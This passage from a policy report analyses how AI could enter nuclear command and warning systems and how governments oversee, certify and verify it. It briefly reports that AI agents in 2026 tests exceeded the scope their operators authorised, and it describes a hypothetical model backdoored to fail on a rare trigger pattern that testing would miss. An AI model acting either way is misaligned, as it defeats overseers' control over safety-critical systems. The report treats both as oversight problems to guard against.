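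Numbers can also look more reliable than they are. Williams and colleagues accept this but argue that words are worse. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30 percent and told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were favourable. That is a good reason to state probabilities in figures, but a weaker reason to make a figure legally or politically decisive, because officials would then have a motive to reach it. In the second illustration, cutting each of the three barriers' estimated failure rates by slightly more than half would bring the total down to the ceiling. Nobody could show from the launch record that the new estimates were wrong, and the Atomic Energy Commission's wish to reassure the public shows that the temptation to adjust them is realistic.

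Saltini and Pan anticipate part of this criticism. They accept that risk assessment handles human and organisational failures poorly, and they would keep several layers of protection whatever the calculation showed. They also concede that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable. They argue that the effort would still be worthwhile because it would show how inadequate it is to promise human control and do nothing more.

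### Finding the weak barrier

The better reply to these objections is that an assessment can identify weak barriers even when its overall probability estimate is unreliable. The Reactor Safety Study is the strongest precedent. Its calculations were flawed, but it identified weaknesses that later mattered at Three Mile Island. However, finding a weakness helps only if someone fixes it, and the study did not prevent the accident even though it came out four years earlier.

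Barrett and colleagues' model shows how ways of reducing the risk can be compared even when the total risk is uncertain. They tested two. The first would keep missile submarines far from the other side's coast, giving leaders more time to check a warning. The second would keep forces at a lower level of alert half the time, and they could not launch on a false alarm during those periods.

| Change made by both countries | Median yearly risk, launch possible in calm or crisis | Median yearly risk, launch possible only in a crisis |
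|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Lower alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Submarines kept at a distance | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Moving the submarines helps more in both versions, although their totals differ by a factor of three or more. The ranking still depends on the model's assumptions, and keeping forces at lower alert nearly all the time might help more. But a government could reasonably conclude from these results that lengthening decision time deserves attention, even if it doesn't accept any of the six percentages.

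In the model, halving the rate of false alarms reduced the estimated risk by less than half. This is because the evidence that officers reject false alarms comes from the alarms they have already rejected, so a system with fewer alarms provides less evidence that they would reject the next one.

Comparing the same system with and without AI is easier than estimating the total risk, because factors that AI leaves unchanged cancel out. Suppose, using the second illustration again, that new software cuts convincing false tracks from one every two years to one every 20, but operators come to trust it and fail to recognize one false track in five instead of one in 50. The risk is then the same as before, and an analyst can work this out without knowing how likely the leader is to launch. A developer who measured only the tenfold drop in false tracks would report a large improvement. Saltini and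 Pan's goal that AI should not raise the risk is therefore easier to check than their ceiling.

The Federation of American Scientists memo, which proposes a risk framework without a numerical ceiling, describes tests that could supply some of the missing figures. Testers would measure how often a model invents information when working with realistic and possibly secret data. They would also observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software and its users together. These simulated attacks could show whether one deception defeats several barriers, which separate tests of each component would miss.

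Such a comparison would still fail if AI also changed how the president responded to an alarm. A false alarm with a persuasive written explanation might be more likely to lead to a launch, and researchers could not estimate the increase from records of past decisions.

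## How governments oversee AI in their own nuclear forces

A risk estimate is useful only if somebody has access to the system and the authority to act on the result. In nuclear forces, that is mostly the government itself, because few others may see the software or test data. The United States publishes more about its rules than the other nuclear-armed states. It has a statutory policy on AI in nuclear forces, a directive on autonomous weapons and a long-established process for certifying nuclear weapons. None of the three properly covers one of the most worrying cases, in which a president, misled by faulty software, gives a valid order.

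### What American law requires

Congress set its policy in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025, the annual defence policy law. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) states that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three concerns: "the functionality of weapons systems", "the validation of communications from command authorities", and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing a president's decision on nuclear use. The section also includes a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that AI could help to secure communications and early-warning networks, improve planning and model how warheads work.

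This binds the government to very little. Congress wrote "should" instead of "shall", set no test or deadline, named no official to certify compliance and required no report. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, claims in its press release *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. That overstates what a statement of policy can do, though an administration would find it awkward to contradict one openly.

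The human action that Congress wanted to protect also comes late in the process, when people carry out a decision the president has already made. The executive branch has pledged to keep a human in the loop both for informing the decision and for carrying it out, and it repeated that pledge in May 2026. The government has not explained publicly how the pledge applies to software that filters or summarises a warning.

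Congress added more detailed duties in the fiscal 2026 act. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions. Those they analyse apply across the Defense Department, not specifically to nuclear forces. Under Section 1533, a team of officials must write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Software built for a warning center or for the few officers who brief the president could easily have fewer users than that. Basumallik and colleagues say more generally that some of the most consequential systems may have few users.

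Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare a policy on advanced AI, including ways to keep humans making the appropriate decisions. The department had to set up the committee by 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The law only requires it to meet once every three months and gives it no staff or budget of its own. Section 1513 requires the department to write security standards for AI systems, covering insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering by adversaries.

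An outright ban on AI launch decisions may be close but is not yet law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 act that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The draft's wording could be read narrowly, as forbidding only a machine that decides by itself, or broadly, as covering any AI that helps a president decide, including the early-warning uses that Congress encouraged two years earlier.

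The House passed its version of the act in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate has not taken up the committee's draft. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that committee leaders were still negotiating a joint text after Thanksgiving. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the bills lapse if Congress doesn't enact a joint text by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate language, is in line to chair the committee, so the ban could return even if this year's bill fails.

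### The directive on autonomous weapons

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 has more force inside the Pentagon than section 1638, but it addresses a different problem. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues quote a congressional analyst who explains that the directive doesn't require manual control. A person may assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

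Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military uses it. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". Since the fiscal 2026 act, the department has had to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and expected duration. In June 2026 the president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year.

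The directive is a reasonable model for reviewing an automated weapon, since it requires named officials to approve the design and the use separately. But a classifier that sorts radar tracks or a language model that summarises intelligence isn't a weapon, so either could influence a nuclear decision without review under the directive.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
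| Section 1638 | Statement of policy in law | Weapon functions, validation of orders, human action in executing a president's decision | Misleading information that reaches the president |
| Executive branch's pledge | Policy, repeated in May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decision | No public definition of human control over "informing" |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon, with waivers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Warning and advice software |
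| Senate committee's 2027 draft | Not law | AI in a decision to launch or detonate | AI in nuclear targeting |

### How nuclear weapons are certified

American officials call the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons "nuclear surety". Hays describes it as the shared task of the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads. The department sets out its part in Instruction 3150.02 and has long applied four standards. A weapon in an accident must not produce a nuclear explosion. Nobody may deliberately arm or launch a weapon without an order from the proper authority. No weapon may be armed or launched by mistake, in normal conditions or in a credible emergency. The weapons must be physically secure.

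Two-person control mainly serves the second standard. It requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise when the other does something wrong. The Air Force has long applied a similar check to the code most critical to arming and launch. In a "nuclear safety cross-check analysis", an organisation independent of the developer looks for errors or hidden instructions that could lead to an unauthorised launch. Approval applies to a particular version in a particular configuration, so a significant change requires another review.

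This process makes sense for locks, launch switches and the software that controls them. However, a false warning can occur without violating any of the four standards. If software mistakenly detects an attack and the president orders retaliation, the order comes from the proper authority, the crews authenticate it correctly and the weapons work as designed. Warning systems have their own certification requirements, but these are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they set a limit on false alarms or require tests with human crews.

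Responsibility for a failure is also unclear. The commander of STRATCOM leads the NC3 enterprise, and the Air Force manages NC3 as a weapon system, but Hays finds that "too many responsibilities" remain divided among other organisations. Because these organisations approve their systems separately, a false alarm caused by one service's sensor, another's software and a third organisation's display could be no single organisation's responsibility.

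The 30 participants in a February 2025 workshop, including people from the executive branch and Congress, knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3 or for comparing them with alternatives (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, 2025). This is fairly good evidence that no public standard existed, but the workshop was unclassified, so a secret one may have existed. The framework due in June 2027 may fill part of the gap if it covers nuclear systems.

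The workshop's point about alternatives deserves more attention. If an AI system is meant to give the president more time, its testers should compare it with other ways of gaining time, such as a change in doctrine. Certification that covers only whether the software works omits this comparison.

### Where machine learning strains the process

An independent reviewer can trace each requirement in conventional software to the code that carries it out, but can't do this for a machine-learning system, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training rather than on written instructions. This also weakens two-person control, because a second officer can't recognise an incorrect step if neither officer can tell what a correct one would look like.

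Testers therefore have to rely on trials. About 3,000 trials without an error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below one in 1,000. But this holds only for situations like those in the trials. Let *u* be the share of real situations that are unlike anything in the test set, *e* the error rate in familiar situations and *n* the error rate in unfamiliar ones. The overall error rate is then

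(1 − *u*)*e* + *un*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software errs in one in 1,000 familiar situations (*e*) and in half of unfamiliar ones (*n*), and that one situation in 100 is unfamiliar. The overall error rate is then about 0.6 percent, six times the rate measured in the tests. More trials of the same kind would make the estimate of *e* more precise but would not help estimate *n*.

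The problem is most serious in missile warning, where testers have to simulate a large attack. If the developer trained the software on the same simulator, a good score may show only that the software has learned the simulator's assumptions. The Federation of American Scientists workshop concluded that AI is riskiest where stakes are high, real data are scarce and humans can do little to check the output. A government could reduce the problem by having a separate organisation build the test attacks and keep them secret from the developer, although the two might still share mistaken ideas about how an adversary would attack.

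Updates also complicate testing, because retraining a model to fix one error can change its answers elsewhere, even if the average score improves. If a developer updated the software every month, testers would need about 36,000 trials a year to re-establish the one-in-1,000 limit for each version. This is feasible for software alone, which can run thousands of cases overnight, but not for tests with crews, which could take years. Crews who have learned one version's typical mistakes may also be unprepared for the next version's.

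Freezing the software would keep the test results valid, but it would leave security flaws unrepaired and the model without data on new missiles. A sensible compromise is to update rarely, test each new version alongside the old one before switching, and keep the old one ready in case the new one has problems.

By contrast, a Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September 2026 promotes continuous feedback and faster delivery. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that it covers national security systems. That legal category includes military command and control. The instruction also has useful safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, have a human approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and record which models, versions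 and significant datasets they used.

Those safeguards matter even if nuclear command systems never run AI, because AI may help write their conventional software. A programmer who accepted plausible but faulty code from an AI assistant could introduce a weakness like NORAD's inadequate message checks in 1980. Automation bias could affect the reviewer of that code just as it affects an officer at a screen.

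Closed commercial models are even harder to certify. Testers who can only send questions and read the answers can't inspect the training data or confirm that the supplier hasn't changed the model since the last test. They are also unlikely to find deliberate sabotage. If someone trained a model to fail on images containing a pattern that occurs by chance in one image in a billion, a million random tests would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it. The September instruction requires approved AI coding services to allow audits, and software contracts in general to give the government enough data rights to maintain and modify what it buys. A nuclear system would need at least the same audit and data rights, plus a fixed copy of the model that the supplier can't alter remotely.

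### Software outside the certified system

Shanahan, former head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks that certifying NC3 alone would leave much of the danger unexamined. He worries about false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. An image classifier in a conventional targeting system and an LLM that writes intelligence summaries might each pass their own tests, yet the classifier could mislabel a vehicle, the LLM could include that label in a summary, and a nuclear planner could read the summary without knowing that AI had produced any of it.

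He proposes mapping how AI in conventional and intelligence systems could influence a nuclear decision, from the most likely paths to the most dangerous ones, and giving the results to senior leaders. He would also require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure takes little effort and would let an officer ask for the original evidence. But the officer still wouldn't know from the disclosure whether the assessment was wrong, and officers would soon stop noticing a label that appeared on every document.

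Shanahan is more worried about AI agents, which can take a series of actions across several systems without a person approving each one. He argues that it will be much harder to enforce what agents must not do than to direct them towards a task. In tests during 2026, agents from more than one developer exceeded the scope their operators had authorised. Testers certifying an agent must therefore examine what it can reach as well as how well it does its job, because an agent with no connection to a launch network can't send it a command, whatever its instructions.

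Shanahan relies on his experience and an argument about how complex systems fail, not on measured failures in NC3. He concedes that some of the effects may not differ much from those of earlier technology. His case for mapping the connections is still strong. Even if AI turned out to be fairly reliable, the map would be useful because inspectors can't check AI without knowing where it is used.

### Can a supplier's terms serve as oversight?

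In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to several developers of LLMs. In February 2026 it fell out with one of them, Anthropic, over restrictions on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic said publicly it would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said they planned neither but wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. They also said a company should not dictate military decisions.

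Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, reports that the Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordering Claude's removal from all military systems. His article is an opinion piece that takes Anthropic's side. He writes that the military considered human-in-the-loop requirements an "unacceptable" delay but cites no official or document, so this is weak evidence of the Pentagon's reasoning.

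The dispute tested whether a supplier can restrain a military customer, though it did not concern nuclear launch. Anthropic's refusal made a disagreement about military AI public, but the company could withhold only its own product and could not stop the Pentagon from turning to competitors with fewer restrictions. In June the president also ordered the department to speed up purchases of advanced models from multiple suppliers, which reduces the influence of any one of them.

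Supplier terms have deeper weaknesses as a form of oversight. A company may be unable to see how a classified unit uses its model, and so can't tell when the unit breaks the terms. It can also relax the terms to win a contract. Even if a company could monitor use and held to its terms, the Pentagon could still fairly object in principle that voters can't remove the company's executives. Getto himself wants limits set in law, not by the Pentagon or Silicon Valley.

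Suddenly withdrawing a model can also create risks. If officers depend on a model and the government orders its removal, they must work without it or adopt a replacement, which will make different mistakes and need its own tests. Contracts for systems near nuclear decisions should therefore guarantee continued access to a tested version while the government and the supplier resolve a dispute. Suppliers are more useful as a source of information, because they know how they trained the model and where it failed in their own tests. The government can require them to disclose this as a condition of purchase.

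### Who checks the checkers

Within the Pentagon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that is separate from the programmes it tests. Under the Senate committee's draft, the office would have to ensure that covered systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. If the office took on one of the department's hardest testing jobs while losing that funding, approvals would probably be based on thin evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 adds pressure to move quickly. Basumallik and colleagues quote its slogan "speed wins" and its claim that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

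The committee would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository covered nuclear warning, it would be one of the bill's most valuable provisions. NORAD kept no such record before June 1980, so Senate investigators had to rely on its officers' estimates.

Congress can demand more, as it did for the B-21 nuclear bomber in the fiscal 2026 act. It required annual reports on the bomber's cost, schedule and performance, and told the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, to assess whether they were adequate. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the act's nuclear provisions, lists no similar requirement for AI in NC3. Congress also strengthened an assistant secretary's role as central policy lead for nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms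 Spending, Tightens Oversight* reports, so legislators at least have one official to question.

GAO's work on NORAD's false alarms is good evidence that auditors can find real faults, but that known faults can remain for years because auditors can't order repairs.

The Pentagon also has an inspector general, who can audit programmes and investigate complaints from staff. By law, however, the defense secretary can stop this work on matters such as sensitive operational plans, and so probably on nuclear command, if national security requires it. The secretary must then inform Congress.

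A panel of outside experts with security clearances could also examine AI in warning and decision support. There is a good precedent from 1990, when three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, reviewed the safety of American nuclear weapons for the House Armed Services Committee. They had access to classified designs and published an unclassified report that called for safety improvements. Members of an AI panel would need to understand both machine learning and nuclear operations, and few people with both kinds of expertise are likely to be independent of the Pentagon and its suppliers.

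All these bodies depend on the executive branch to hand over information and carry out the law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department*, a commentary from autumn 2026, argues that the administration has refused to follow some provisions of the fiscal 2026 act, and that Congress can respond only with its own powers, such as withholding money or holding hearings. A news item on the page of Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that President Trump has also directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work. That could slow inquiries about closed models, because the supplier may hold the best evidence about them. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony and a new oversight subcommittee.

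Secrecy limits what overseers can tell the public. Some of it is justified, because an adversary that knew which false tracks fooled a classifier could imitate them. But a government could reveal much about how it tests these systems without helping an attacker, including whether an independent organisation tested a system, whether the tests involved crews and whether the system is tested again after each update. Without such facts, outsiders can't distinguish a system that passed a demanding inspection from one that nobody inspected.

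### Britain, France, Russia and China

The other four recognised nuclear powers have made public statements about human control but disclose much less about how they would check it. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy, quoted by the Arms Control Association, promises "human political control of our nuclear weapons" regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. Britain could keep this promise while using AI extensively in warning or planning. France's national report to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to a pledge France made jointly with Britain and the United States in 2022. Britain and France both have defence nuclear safety authorities, but these answer to ministers in the governments whose weapons they oversee.

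Russia was long the exception among the five. In its report to the same conference, it said that human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. This is the closest it had come to a public commitment, although oversight by the leadership is not independent. Russia had also objected in 2024 to putting terms such as "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit for a treaty, but testers would need to define and measure at least some of these qualities before certifying an AI system.

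China's November 2025 white paper calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for weapons to remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording is close to the aims of American surety policy, and neither addresses authorised actions that result from faulty information. None of these statements names an independent tester, an error limit or a procedure for approving updates. The governments may have all of these in secret, and China in particular has a strong interest in keeping control over its own forces, but a rival planning for a crisis cannot know whether these safeguards exist.

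## International commitments and how they could be checked

A government that can't see inside a rival's nuclear command has to rely mostly on the rival's public statements. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now said something similar. Some of these promises allow machines a much larger role than others, and no outsider can check whether governments keep them.

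### What the seven states promised

The exact words, as the Arms Control Association quotes them, vary more than the apparent consensus suggests.

| Statement | Key words | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, joint paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Critical steps before and after the decision |
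| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | Humans "take the ultimate responsibility"; "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps including those short of use |
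| Russia, national report, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |
| United States, national report, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Steps before and after the decision |

Pakistan, the seventh state, supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

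Some of these statements cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the actions that inform and carry out that decision. The next table applies both kinds to four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Promise covers the decision only | Promise covers informing and executing |
|---|---|---|
| Software launches without any human choice | Broken | Broken |
| A leader switches on automatic retaliation in advance | Arguably kept | Broken |
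| Software reports an attack, nobody checks it, and a leader orders a launch | Kept | Broken |
| An officer approves the software's report after a glance, and a leader orders a launch | Kept | Arguably kept |

A leader who switches on an automatic system during a crisis could claim to have already made the decision to launch, but it would be much harder to claim that humans were carrying it out. A promise that covers only the decision may therefore fail to rule out even a dead hand, which most people assume it forbids.

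The longer promise is better, but it doesn't specify what the human has to do. An officer who glances at a screen is involved in informing the president, and in the experiments on automation bias, people in that position accepted wrong output quite often.

The American wording has also changed. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration dropped the word "critical" and added "in all cases". Read literally, the new promise is broader, since it covers everything that informs the president. But it requires only "a human", so one person anywhere between the satellite and the president might be enough to satisfy it. Both versions also apply to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which the other statements in the table don't mention.

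Russia's statements describe its current practice, not a commitment. In 2024 it objected to terms that international law doesn't define, including "meaningful human control", so it would probably refuse to sign Pakistan's version. India narrowed its wording during 2026. In February its foreign secretary spoke of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", but in October its delegate, Manish Tewari, told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Tewari also conceded that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

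The longer wording has spread mainly through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in South Korea repeats the 2022 language and calls this kind of control "especially crucial". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but the Arms Control Association lists no endorsement by China, India or Russia. The United States launched a separate Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, also without legal force. Its February draft included the sentence on nuclear weapons, but the version other states joined that November left it out.

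### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It was the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urged nuclear-weapon states that haven't yet done so to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked these states to explain voluntarily how they put this into practice, "without prejudice to national security". Finally, it called for common understandings and for confidence-building measures, which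 are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other.

The demand applies to whole systems, so it is broader than any of the national pledges. It could cover software that reroutes messages around a damaged link. But "oversight" is a loose term that a human on the loop might satisfy. The resolution is not legally binding.

Six of the nine votes against the resolution came from nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the other three as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The preamble takes note of the pledge by Biden and Xi and the one by Britain and France, so the United States, Britain and France voted against a text that cites their own pledges.

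Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the reasons governments gave. The United States, Britain and France said they could not support a text that didn't reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the issue before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. Pakistan objected that the resolution overlooked risks outside NC3 and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they disclose.

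The Western complaint is accurate, because the only benefits in the text are for verifying and carrying out disarmament. But the resolution does not ban AI from NC3, so supporting it would not have required states to give up better early warning. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. Their explanation is an inference, but it accounts for the votes against the resolution better than the missing paragraph on benefits does.

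Russia's objection is weaker because the nuclear-weapon states have not held the discussion it wanted. Pakistan has the best case on substance, since AI that finds submarines or guides conventional missiles can threaten a nuclear force without being part of any state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed the same day by 167 to 5. Russia and the United States opposed it, but Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so their difficulty with resolution 80/23 was probably its nuclear content rather than the UN discussing military AI. The United States had supported a similar general resolution in 2024. This time it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of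 AI*).

### What the talks of 2026 produced

Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the General Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had an earlier chance to reach an agreement at their review conference that spring, but it ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The American, French and Russian reports to that conference therefore remain only national statements.

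Less is known about talks among the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. The Russian news site Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that they are holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI risks. But in its factsheet, last reviewed in July, the Association reported "no active discussions" among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. Consultations may have begun since then, or may cover the subject only in general terms. No joint text on AI is publicly known to have come out of them.

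In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which match on both points, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. In its readout, China also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", as a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) notes. That wording is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi but vaguer, since it doesn't specify which decisions humans must make.

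The governments promised another exchange by November, and the two presidents met again that month at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He then gave a narrower version: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Unlike the first version, this might not cover a drone choosing its target.

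China's account is more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding is therefore weaker evidence of a commitment than the 2024 statement, which is at least specific about nuclear weapons.

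Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November for the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control over nuclear use, but their declaration doesn't include one. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. In its fourth and final point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* lists AI among the areas in which they pledged closer cooperation, but any such pledge must have been made outside the declaration.

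The leaders set no date, format or level for the dialogue. Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and was not binding, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC discussions had also covered "containing the growth of nuclear weapons". However, the leaders announced no talks on limiting arsenals. The 2026 meetings produced a channel for AI incidents and promises of further talks, but no agreed rule on AI in nuclear command.

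### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control has mostly limited things that inspectors can count. Satellites can photograph silos, and inspectors visiting a base can look at missiles. Software is much harder to verify because engineers can copy it in seconds and replace it once the inspectors have left. A computer running a simple filter also looks the same from outside as one running a neural network.

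A small violation can also matter far more than it would under a limit on missiles. A few undeclared missiles would hardly change the balance between large arsenals, but a single automated link to a state's launch network, in the wrong place, might be able to launch a whole force. Such a link would also be harder to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has 100 nuclear sites and inspectors visit ten at random. If it has hidden extra missiles at 20 sites, the inspectors have about a 90 percent chance of visiting at least one of them. If it has hidden one automated link at one site, the chance is only 10 percent, even assuming they would recognise the link when they saw it.

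Inspection could also expose secrets that protect nuclear forces. To confirm that no AI system could send a launch order, inspectors would want to see the network diagram and the code. An enemy that obtained the diagram would know which links to cut. With a copy of a warning model, it could try millions of false missile tracks until it found some that the model classified as real.

These risks are greatest for a state that already fears a disarming first strike. Such a state also has the strongest reason to automate retaliation, so the governments that others would most want to inspect are the least likely to agree to inspections.

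### What a state could show

A government could still disclose something about its arrangements without handing over its code. Pravda.Ru attributes several technical proposals to unnamed experts. They include physically isolating launch systems from networks that run analytical AI, one-way data links, and mechanical "two-key" authentication. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, but the proposals use standard engineering and can be judged on their merits.

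Physical separation is the easiest to demonstrate. Visitors to a launch control center could follow the cables leaving the equipment and see that none led to a computer running AI. Separate sites, like the one to which the US Air Force moved software testing after the November 1979 false alarm, would be even easier to show. But visitors can't rule out connections they didn't see, such as a radio receiver, a buried cable or a temporary connection that engineers removed before the visit.

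A one-way data link, also called a data diode, lets information pass in only one direction. In an optical version, one side has a transmitter and the other only a receiver, so nothing can travel back. An inspector could check this hardware without reading any of the data.

What a data diode protects depends on the direction of its one-way link. A link that carries status reports out of a launch network could keep intruders from using it to send a command in. In the arrangement that Pravda.Ru describes, the links carry intelligence data into command centers, where human operators must handle it. This would stop malware from using the link to send anything out, but a false report of an attack could still come in. A data diode is therefore some evidence against automated launch when it only lets data out of the launch network, but it is never evidence that leaders receive accurate warnings.

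Mechanical keys have a similar advantage, because a visiting officer can watch two people turn them and see that nothing happens when only one does. Rivals could also invite each other to observe an exercise with crews at every step. The host would choose the site, rehearse the crew and use equipment it was willing to show, so the exercise would prove that a human procedure exists but not that it is the only one. Observers would learn more if they could decide when a simulated false alarm reached the crew, because the host would find it harder to script the response. Few governments would allow this, because it could show a rival how crews judge an alarm.

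A government could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its software, a short string of characters calculated from the code. Changing a single line of code would change the fingerprint, but nobody could reconstruct the code from it. After an accident, the government could show the code to a trusted investigator and prove that it was the version fingerprinted earlier, though not that its computers had been running that version.

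All of these methods are better at confirming that a human step exists than at ruling out an automated route around it. They reveal even less about software that informs a decision. An observer could confirm that an officer sits between the warning system and the president, but not how often that officer accepts a mistaken warning.

### What hotlines and notifications can do

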